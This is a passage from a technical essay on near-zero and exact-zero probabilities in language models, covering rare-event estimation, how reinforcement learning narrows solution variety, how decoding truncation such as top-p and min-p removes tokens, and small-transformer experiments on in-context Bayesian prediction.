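Their other two methods therefore extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on ordinary inputs. One splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those give the target the highest logit. The other fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

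Both importance-sampling methods did better than recombining activations, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The random walk worked best on the larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same benchmark in July 2026. They first changed the scoring. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite when a method estimates exactly zero, so they had adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu's score for an estimate $p$ of a true probability $q$ is

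$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, the penalty is about the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. A higher $\alpha$ increases the penalty for underestimates.

The new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how far the target token's logit is above or below the highest other logit. It discards those scoring below a threshold, copies the rest, and randomly changes the copies while keeping their scores above the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target ranks first. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time, an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes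 about 30 rounds.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with recombining activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for those tokens because its search failed to find inputs where they ranked first. The reference runs had found such inputs, so the true probabilities were not zero.

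Even the reference values are imprecise for probabilities this small. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ ranks first only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48 percent from chance alone. Another problem is that the new method can find activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu also note that nobody has tested whether their results hold for models of modern size.

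Other researchers estimate the frequency of whole behaviours. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Rico Angell and colleagues that steers a model towards harmful responses, samples from the steered version, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would respond that way to the same prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often random prompts lead to severe behaviour, including for commercial models that outsiders can only query. Its estimates agree closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers tried both, but the researchers don't claim that they are accurate for much rarer events. Current methods therefore can't reliably tell a probability of $10^{-15}$ from one of $10^{-20}$ for a behaviour that can take many forms.

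### What reinforcement learning gains and loses

The most extensive evidence about effective zeros comes from models trained to solve problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it more likely to use abilities it already has.

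In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues distinguish exact support from practical access. Training doesn't change exact support over texts, because the model has a softmax both before and after. To measure practical access, they add up the probabilities of all the correct responses to a question and call the question accessible if the total is above some threshold $\varepsilon$. Training can therefore make a question accessible or inaccessible without creating or removing any exact zeros.

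The researchers counted a question as solved if at least one of a fixed number of responses passed the check. They drew up to 8,192 responses per maths question from the models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions. They used a temperature of 0.6 and truncated sampling, so some responses with nonzero softmax probability could never appear. They used the same settings before and after training and compared the results question by question.

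| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (maths, 256 responses) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
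| Kangheng-OVR-7B (visual maths) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Compared with its base model, the version before this training, ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 questions, only 9 of them in maths, and lost 175.

Some of these changes must be due to luck. If a model's chance of success on a question is 1 in 8,192, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 8,192 attempts. Two identical models would therefore often differ on such questions. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

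The models usually became more accurate on a single attempt even as they stopped solving some questions. The next table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in five tasks from the Reasoning Gym collection.

| Task | One attempt, base | One attempt, ProRL | Many attempts, base | Many attempts, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 40 (1,024 attempts) | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 100 (1,024) | 88 |
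| Hard graph colouring | 12 | 96 | 100 (2,048) | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88 | 90 (4,096) | 100 |
| Patterns in rows of digits | 1 | 4 | 57 (2,048) | 68 |

On leg counting, ProRL reached 30 percent after two attempts and then solved nothing more in the next 1,022, while the base model was still improving when the test ended. In hard graph colouring, ProRL made correct answers much easier to get, but the base model could also have produced them with enough attempts. In the last two rows, ProRL did better at every number of attempts tested. The base model was still improving, so these results don't prove that it couldn't solve the remaining puzzles.

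The checker looks only at final answers, which is one reason to doubt the losses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. With that many attempts per problem, the base model solved 93.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 83.3 percent for ProRL-1.5B-v1. Some of the base model's advantage may come from making more varied guesses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even infrequent false acceptances can affect results when a model gets many attempts.

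The paper also includes a test that doesn't depend on sampling, which measures the perplexity that ProRL and its base model assign to written solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On problems that ProRL no longer solved, its perplexity was higher than the base model's in every comparison. For Sonnet 4's solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, perplexity rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. That is a modest change per token, but it makes an exact text of 1,000 tokens about $10^{96}$ times less probable. The chance of solving the problem doesn't fall by nearly that much, since there are many ways to write a solution.

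### Why training concentrates probability

Rewarding correct answers doesn't have to narrow a model's range. Wu and colleagues analyse an ideal form of training that multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor and rescales the rest. If the total probability of the correct responses starts at $c$, training changes it to

$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c},$$

where $\beta$ measures the strength of the training. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of $e^{\beta}$. No correct response becomes less probable, and the chance of solving a problem can't fall for any number of attempts.

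In ordinary training on text, the data can supply a token that the model had almost ruled out. Reinforcement learning uses only responses the model samples, so the model has to produce a rare response itself before training can reward it. If a response has a probability of $10^{-12}$ and training draws a million samples, training will almost certainly never reward it, and its probability can be as hard to raise as an exact zero.

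Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, describe how common tokens become even more likely during training. A token that the model picks nine times as often has nine times as many chances to be rewarded. Penalties can have the same effect. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model picks B and is penalized for a wrong answer. Lowering B's log-probability by gradient descent also raises the logits of A and C in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.980, 0.016 and 0.004, so C loses more than half its probability even though the model never picked it.

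Peng and colleagues tracked the most probable tokens during training and found that the leading one gained while plausible alternatives fell behind. They also give a formula for how many different tokens to expect from $K$ independent draws at the same point in a text:

$$\sum_v \left(1-(1-p_v)^K\right).$$

An alternative with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 23 percent chance of appearing at least once in 256 draws. If training lowers its probability to one in a million, that chance falls to about 0.03 percent.

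Current commercial models also concentrate their outputs heavily on a few answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduces *ModeBench*, a set of problems with several correct solutions each, to count how many of them a model finds. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, eight per graph, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph. On Python problems with several hundred valid answers on average, 512 attempts per problem yielded between one and four of them.

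Those tests covered only finished models, so they can't show that reinforcement learning caused the concentration. In the same paper, the researchers trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of problem. Its correct solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 cases. This may not matter to a user who needs just one correct colouring, but it does matter if the favoured approach fails on a harder problem.

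A rare solution may also be out of reach only because the model never starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning and, at several stages of training, sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 new problems. The share of all solutions that the model found rose from 0.097 before training to 0.337 at step 50, then fell to 0.111 by step 275. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5 to 29 percent.

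Zhou and Li then supplied the opening of a neglected solution, such as "4 ×", and let the model finish. For openings that the final model rarely chose, this raised the chance of a valid solution with that opening from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. The final model also finished from supplied openings better than the step-50 model did, so training had improved its ability to carry out these solutions while making it much less likely to begin them. A model may therefore have the knowledge to produce an answer even when it gives that answer a very low probability, and a few words in the prompt may be enough to bring it out.

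### When training expands access

Long solutions are the clearest case where training can turn an effective zero into a likely output. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90 percent raises the probability of the whole solution to about 12 percent, a more than 100,000-fold increase. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of ProRL's gains on tasks such as graph colouring, where the base model could do the separate operations but seldom combined them all. The gains may also come from ProRL learning to write answers in the format the checker expects, although Wu and colleagues corrected for many differences in format before scoring.

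Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse when training can find such combinations. Their simplified model already has the skills and must learn which to use at each step. Training makes a skill more probable at a given step if using it there raises the chance of a correct final answer, and less probable if using it lowers that chance. If the right skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, training finds the correct sequence, and the number of updates grows only with the square of the sequence's length.

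A weak starting model can reverse that advantage. Suppose the correct first step leads to a right answer only 1 percent of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a crude shortcut works 10 percent of the time. Training will then favour the shortcut. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training can settle on the wrong sequence even for very simple problems, and even though every correct step had a positive probability at the start.

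Changes to the training method can reduce the losses. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written solutions, using the same base model and maths problems for both. With 256 attempts per question, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of questions solved on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On the Minerva maths test, reinforcement learning solved 41 percent of questions with one attempt, compared with 36 percent for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, it solved 55 percent, compared with 67 percent for supervised fine-tuning. The written solutions may have helped by showing the model steps that it would rarely have sampled itself.

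Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning but shared part of the reward for a correct token among the other leading candidates. They also penalised the top token more heavily when it led to a wrong answer. With these changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths tests was 17.6 percent higher than the base model's with one attempt and 4.1 percent higher with 256 attempts.

D'Aliberti and colleagues propose a method that saves one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally, even if the model stops producing some of them. This improved accuracy and variety across three model sizes. The method can't help with a solution the model has never found, so finding one for the first time still depends on whether it is probable enough to appear in the samples.

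## How sampling settings put exact zeros back

The softmax gives every token a positive probability, but a separate step, decoding, determines which token the model writes. Common decoding settings change small probabilities to exactly zero, so those tokens can't appear in the text a user sees.

### From probabilities to a chosen token

The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes it as a distribution with all its mass on that token, so every other token has probability zero.

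Other methods draw a token at random, often after adjusting the temperature $T$. Dividing the logits by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Temperatures below 1 favour the likeliest tokens and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At any temperature above zero, all the probabilities stay positive. (A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention it stands for greedy choice.)

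Truncated sampling picks a set of allowed tokens, gives the rest a probability of zero, and rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k allows the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, allows tokens from the most probable down until their total probability reaches $p$. Min-p allows every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one.

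The table applies these rules to five tokens with probabilities of 0.62, 0.25, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01.

| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.843 | 0.137 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Top-k with $k = 2$ | 0.713 | 0.287 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 0.646 | 0.260 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
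| Min-p at 0.05 | 0.646 | 0.260 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p at 0.95 | 0.860 | 0.140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.95, then temperature 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.137 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p at 0.95 keeps three tokens because A and B add up to only 0.87. Min-p at 0.05 has a cutoff of 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.031, and D's probability is just below it.

The last two rows differ because temperature changes the probabilities that top-p adds up. If a temperature of 2 were applied first, top-p at 0.95 would keep all five tokens. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, truncates before applying temperature by default. The order doesn't matter for top-k because temperature never changes the tokens' ranking.

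The masks that enforce valid code or a fixed format set zeros at this stage too.

By the product rule, a text has a probability of zero if even one of its tokens is excluded. Excluded tokens aren't necessarily rare, since top-p at 0.95 can remove a token with a probability of almost 5 percent. Token E would have a 47 percent chance of appearing at least once in 64 draws from the softmax, but with top-p at 0.95 it will never appear.

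### The case for cutting the tail

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the best-known defence of truncation. They treat a language model's next-word distribution as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\, Q,$$

where $P^*$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is nearly uniform over the vocabulary. A model that can't tell exactly which words are impossible does best under cross-entropy by giving a little probability to all of them, as smoothing did in older word-count models. Truncation tries to undo this by keeping only the words to which $P^*$ gives positive probability.

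To illustrate the danger of smoothing, they use a model that predicts each word from counts of five-word sequences. After it was smoothed with a uniform distribution, the model produced nonsense as soon as it drew a word outside its counts, because it had no data for the context that followed. Even if only 1 percent of the probability at each step is on bad continuations, the chance of avoiding them all is about 37 percent over 100 tokens and 0.004 percent over 1,000.

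Hewitt and colleagues also distinguish scoring text from generating it. A model should give bad text a positive probability when scoring it, so that it can rank one bad text above another, but it shouldn't generate either one. On this view, zeros in the decoder don't conflict with the reasons for avoiding zeros in a prior.

Their theory implies that top-p often cuts the wrong words. When a document begins with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other word. Smoothing can't account for all of those other probabilities. Even if a fifth of the distribution came from uniform smoothing, each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 would get only 0.000004 from it, so nearly all of a 1 percent probability must come from $P^*$.

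Hewitt and colleagues therefore suggest epsilon-sampling, which cuts only words below a small fixed probability, such as 0.0003. It works badly after a word like "The", where thousands of continuations are reasonable and most have low probabilities. Their preferred method, eta-sampling, lowers the cutoff when the distribution is spread out.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a high enough probability cutoff excludes every impossible token, meaning one whose true probability is zero. For example, if the model always gives a token at least 95 percent of its true probability, it gives the possible tokens at least 0.95 in total, which leaves at most 0.05 for the impossible ones. More generally, if the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than $\delta$, any token it gives a probability above $1-e^{-\delta}$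 must be possible.

With the 95 percent figure, tokens A, B and C in the table are certainly possible, but D and E might not be. Cutting D and E guarantees that the model never writes an impossible token, but may also exclude possible ones. Nobody knows $\delta$ for a real model, so users choose cutoffs by trial and error.

### Using the bottleneck to keep unlikely tokens

Finlayson and colleagues also found a way to identify some possible tokens without a cutoff. It uses the softmax bottleneck, which limits the distributions a model can output. If the model outputs the best distribution it can for a context, the average of the tokens' lists of numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities, must equal the average weighted by the true probabilities. A token must then be possible if every distribution with that average gives it some probability.

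For example, suppose each list is a single number, and the numbers for three tokens are 0, 1 and 10. If the network outputs −0.2, the logits are 0, −0.2 and −2, and the softmax probabilities are 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The weighted average is about 1.11. Without the third token, the average could not exceed 1, so the third token must be possible. Either of the other two could be impossible, since the remaining pair could still average 1.11. The method can therefore confirm only the third token, which is the least probable. Any probability cutoff low enough to keep it would also keep the other two.

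At settings close to greedy decoding, this method did better than cutoffs in pilot tests of open-ended writing. The proof assumes that training has found the best possible output for each context, which real training only approximates.

### What truncation removes from human writing

If the tail is mostly smoothing, human writers should seldom choose tokens from it. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, using fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports. At each point in a text, they checked whether truncation would have excluded the human writer's token in five open models. Top-k excluded about 18 percent of the human tokens with $k = 10$ and about 8 percent with $k = 50$. Top-p excluded about 8 percent at 0.9 and about 4 percent at 0.95.

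A passage of 100 tokens therefore contains about eight that top-p at 0.9 would have made impossible. If exclusions were independent, only about one such passage in 4,000 would have no excluded tokens. Exclusions may cluster, so this estimate is rough, but a model with these settings couldn't reproduce most human writing word for word.

The results also challenge the idea that the tail is mostly smoothing. In a second analysis, top-p at 0.9 removed an average of 8 percent of the models' probability and 8.8 percent of the human tokens. For top-k with $k = 10$, the figures were 18 and 18.8 percent. People used the tail about as often as the models predicted, and they would have used it less if much of it were smoothing. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that this match doesn't prove the models are accurate, because the right total could be spread over the wrong tokens. That would fit LeBrun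 and colleagues' finding that models give too much probability to garbled sentences and too little to rare but good ones.

Epsilon-sampling did better than top-p here, as Hewitt and colleagues' theory predicts. With a cutoff of 0.0003, it allowed a similar number of tokens on average to top-p at 0.9, but excluded 4.2 percent of human-written tokens, compared with 8.8 percent for top-p.

### The dispute over min-p

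Min-p became popular after a 2024 paper by Minh Nhat Nguyen and colleagues reported that it produced better and more varied text than other methods, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling without truncation. Only one of their 12 statistical comparisons of min-p with the alternatives favoured min-p after they corrected for the number of tests.

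They also tested nine small models, before and after instruction training, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation method. Min-p's best scores were generally no better than the other methods' when each method got the same number of tries at finding good settings. In a second human study by the original team, min-p did best at high temperatures, where all the methods scored worse than at temperature 1.

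La Rosa's explanation, which fits both sides' results, is that truncation improves accuracy mainly when a high temperature has already damaged a model's output. La Rosa tested 13 open models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, mostly because they rambled until they hit the length limit or never gave an answer. La Rosa tested truncation on four of these six models. Every method improved their accuracy at 1.3, and the best one brought it to within six points of its level at 0.7.

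La Rosa also ran the truncation tests on six of the more robust models. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, none of the methods clearly beat plain sampling. Each test had only 50 questions, so La Rosa couldn't rule out gains of up to 9 points. The models had at most 12 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so the results may not hold for large reasoning models.

Without truncation, very high temperatures can also ruin creative writing. In *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT-5 judged stories sampled at a temperature of 1.5, and plain sampling won none of its comparisons with min-p. That temperature increases the tail's share of the probability, so the result is weak evidence of how harmful the tail is at a temperature of 1.

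### Bringing a token back with a longer prompt

Truncation happens after the model has computed its logits and leaves the model unchanged, so the zeros it creates in a single prediction aren't dogmatic. Suppose a user adds a sentence to the prompt that raises token E's logit by 3, multiplying its odds by about 20. Its softmax probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.17, making it the third most probable token, and top-p at 0.95 now allows it. A Bayesian who had given E a prior of zero would have kept it at zero after seeing the new sentence.

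The decoder assigned E zero probability, but the model never did. The decoder recalculates its zeros at every step and doesn't carry them forward as beliefs.

### When a model reads its own output

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before answering, and each step becomes part of the context for the next. If truncation prevents a step from appearing, later steps cannot build on it, so a zero can last because the context never changes in a way that would remove it.

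Repetition is the clearest example. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME mathematics competition. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating itself in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, did so in only 4 percent. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops.

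Pipis and colleagues describe one mechanism that requires only that the correct step be hard to identify. Suppose a model should move forward 70 percent of the time and go back to restate a fact 30 percent of the time, but can't distinguish the right forward step from four others. It then does best by giving each of the five forward steps 14 percent and the restatement 30 percent. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable step, so it always restates the fact, even though moving forward has a total probability of 70 percent. If the restatement returns the model to a similar position, it restates the fact again, and Pipis and colleagues note that models assign more probability to a repetition the longer it goes on.

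This resembles the AIXI agent that never tries the action that would disprove its fears. In both cases, the system's own choices prevent it from seeing the evidence that would change its behaviour. But a loop is easier to break from outside, because a user's message or a search tool's output enters the context without passing through the decoder, so it can contain steps that the decoder would have blocked.

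Plain random sampling can break a loop too, but it doesn't teach the model which step is right. At high temperatures, the smaller OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B.

Truncation can even make it impossible for a text to end. Suppose token E is the end marker and the five probabilities stay the same at every step. Sampling from the softmax stops within 1,000 tokens more than 99.99 percent of the time, while top-p at 0.95 never stops. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* proves that this can happen with greedy choice, top-k and top-p. The proof uses a network that always ranks the end marker last, so any rule that drops even one token produces endless text with probability 1, whereas sampling from the full softmax does so with probability 0.

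The paper's experiments on trained networks also produced runaway texts. One of its remedies allows the end marker at every step, however improbable.

### Training on truncated samples

Truncation also affects which behaviour reinforcement learning can reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, recommends using top-p or top-k here to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets. But it warns that training becomes unstable if the sampler excludes tokens that the copy of the model being trained still gives positive probability.

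The five-token example shows how the problem arises. Suppose every sampled token gets the same score. If the samples come from the softmax, the pushes on each token's logit cancel out on average. If they come from top-p at 0.95, the average push is proportional to the score times the difference between the truncated and original probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated minus original | +0.026 | +0.010 | +0.004 | −0.030 | −0.010 |

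A positive score therefore lowers D and E and a negative score raises them, even though the model never tried either and so there is no evidence about them.

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) explain in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* why these pushes don't balance in practice. Training commonly scores each response relative to the average for the same problem, so the scores add up to zero across responses. But failed responses tend to be longer, so more tokens have negative scores than positive ones. Training then moves probability into the tail, which widens the mismatch and speeds up the drift.

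A model with 2 billion parameters was trained on maths problems, using top-k sampling with $k = 20$ followed by top-p at 0.95. When responses that ran over the length limit counted as failures, accuracy on new problems fell from 45.8 percent to 28.1 percent after 25 steps and to zero after 50.

DeepSeek fixes this by recording which tokens the sampler allowed at each step and giving all the others a probability of zero in the learner too. With this correction, Wang and colleagues' model trained stably and reached 69.2 percent accuracy after 100 steps.

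Reweighting the samples removes little of the unwanted push. The usual correction multiplies each sampled token's contribution by the learner's probability divided by the sampler's. For A, B and C, that ratio is always 0.96, so the correction shrinks the push by 4 percent and leaves its direction unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' short runs, the correction left 98 percent of the effect.

Of all the zeros that sampling creates, those under DeepSeek's fix come closest to being dogmatic. The excluded tokens' logits no longer appear in the learner's formula, so that step of training has no direct effect on them, whether the response succeeds or fails. The sampler also generates the training data, so an excluded token can't appear there later, whereas it could in ordinary training on text. It can return only if changes to the weights it shares with other tokens and contexts raise it above the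 cutoff, or if the model later trains on text from another source.

Developers can avoid exact zeros by turning truncation off during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) does this with a temperature of 1 and no top-p or top-k limit, so every token keeps a chance of appearing and earning a reward. Wang and colleagues surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes, and found an uncorrected mismatch in 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training.

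### Who controls the settings in late 2026

Some providers now restrict these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists the values allowed for that earlier model on Amazon's cloud service: temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 but below 1, and top-k is unavailable. These limits rule out greedy choice, and the strictest top-p allowed removes at most 1 percent of the probability at each step.

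OpenAI's reference for its chat interface listed a default temperature of 1 when La Rosa checked it in July 2026. A user who sees only samples can't tell whether a provider truncates the distribution.

People who run open models themselves have full control over the sampling settings, but the defaults often exclude low-probability tokens. La Rosa lists llama.cpp's defaults as top-k 40, top-p 0.95, min-p 0.05 and temperature 0.8. NVIDIA recommends temperature 1 and top-p 0.95 for running DeepSeek-V3.2 locally. Setting top-p to 1 and turning off the other limits makes every token possible again, except any that a format mask or rounding removes.

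## Experiments with models trained on a known set of hypotheses

Nobody can list the hypotheses that a language model learned from the internet, so it is hard to tell whether a particular one is missing. Researchers therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial data. They choose a set of functions, generate examples from them, and train a network to predict each output from the examples before it. Then they freeze the weights and give the network examples of a function outside the set. If its predictions come to match the new function, the network has learned in context a hypothesis that had zero probability in its training data.

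### Why prediction training gives approximate Bayesian answers

Each training prompt begins with a random choice of function $l$ from the set. The network sees a context $x$, made up of some input–output pairs and a new input, and predicts the new output $y$. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true distribution of $y$ for someone who sees the context but doesn't know $l$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the network's prediction. The average cross-entropy loss is

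$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The network has no influence on the first term, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. But $p$ is the prediction of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution the researchers used to pick functions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_l p(y \mid x, l)\, p(l \mid x).$$

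A network that minimises its loss makes Bayesian predictions, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Müller and colleagues point out that an exact match requires unlimited data, a network that can represent $p$, and training that finds the best weights. A function outside the known set of hypotheses has no term in the Bayesian sum, so the ideal network gives it a dogmatic zero probability.

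Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how closely networks match exact Bayesian prediction. They trained one two-layer transformer on tosses of coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On coins of the first kind, an exact Bayesian predictor with the narrower prior saves 2.290 bits over 256 tosses compared with one that has the broader prior. The first transformer saved 2.293 bits compared with the second.

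### Averages that pass for new functions

Müller and colleagues trained transformers with four or eight layers on prompts of up to 100 noisy points, and compared their predictions with the exact Bayesian ones. Networks trained only on step functions predicted smooth curves, because many different steps could have produced the same points, and averaging steps at slightly different positions gives a gradual slope. Networks trained on sine waves of one frequency predicted a nearly flat line when the points came from a wave of another frequency. No position of the training wave fitted clearly best, so the possible waves cancelled out in the average.

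The third test used networks trained on sine waves and on sloped lines, but never on a combination of the two. These networks could still fit a slightly sloped sine wave, which earlier researchers had thought impossible. The exact Bayesian average did the same, so a function can sometimes be predicted well even when its prior probability is zero.

However, networks still predicted some functions badly even when an average could match them exactly. Müller and colleagues trained networks on single steps, up or down, and gave them points that went up and then came down again. For example, suppose the true function is 0.5 in the middle third of the range and 0 on either side. A step from −0.5 up to 0.5 and a step from 0.5 down to −0.5 average out to this shape. But each step misses every point in the outer thirds by 0.5, which is five times the standard deviation of the noise. A small step from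 0 to 0.24 never misses by more than 0.26. With four points in each third, the small step is more than $10^{32}$ times as probable as either large one, and more points make the ratio even larger. The exact Bayesian prediction was therefore much too flat, and so was the network's. The reasoner who considered only biases of 0.3 and 0.6 for a fair coin failed in the same way.

An average can have the right shape even when the probabilities behind it are wrong. An equal mix of the two large steps implies that points in the outer thirds lie near −0.5 or near 0.5, but they all lie near 0. Müller and colleagues report only the networks' mean predictions, so the networks may have handled new functions less well than those results suggest.

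The networks also departed from Bayes' rule, and sometimes predicted better as a result. As the number of points from a sloped sine wave grew, the exact Bayesian prediction got worse because the posterior weight shifted towards a single wrong function, but the network kept predicting a sloped sine wave. The prompts were no longer than those in training, so unfamiliar length can't explain the difference.

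### Very unlikely data and impossible data

An exact Bayesian treats a probability of $10^{-30}$ differently from zero, but Müller and colleagues found no such difference in their networks. They tested the network trained on single steps by gradually moving the groups of points in the prompt apart, which made the data less likely under the prior. The network matched the Bayesian prediction at first, but later it roughly copied the value of the nearest point in the prompt, even though the data still had a positive probability.

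This is because the training data almost certainly contains no prompts of either kind. The longest training runs used 400,000 steps of 64 prompts, or about 26 million prompts. A kind of prompt with a probability far below one in 26 million would probably never appear, so the training loss would not depend on the network's answer to it. The amount of training therefore determines which positive probabilities are effective zeros in these networks.

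When a prompt is impossible under every hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, but a network still produces an output. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on only two inputs, with 0 as the correct output for 0 and 1 for 1. All of them learned this, but their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely with their random starting weights. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made the networks agree much more closely.

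Real prompts can fall outside the training data in this way too. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply" to a model that has mostly seen the word used in programming to mean "undo". They prove that examples of the intended task can outweigh one unfamiliar instruction, with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of examples. The proof needs an assumption about how the model treats the instruction, because the training data don't determine this. It also requires the task itself to have a positive prior.

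### Falling back on the best familiar function

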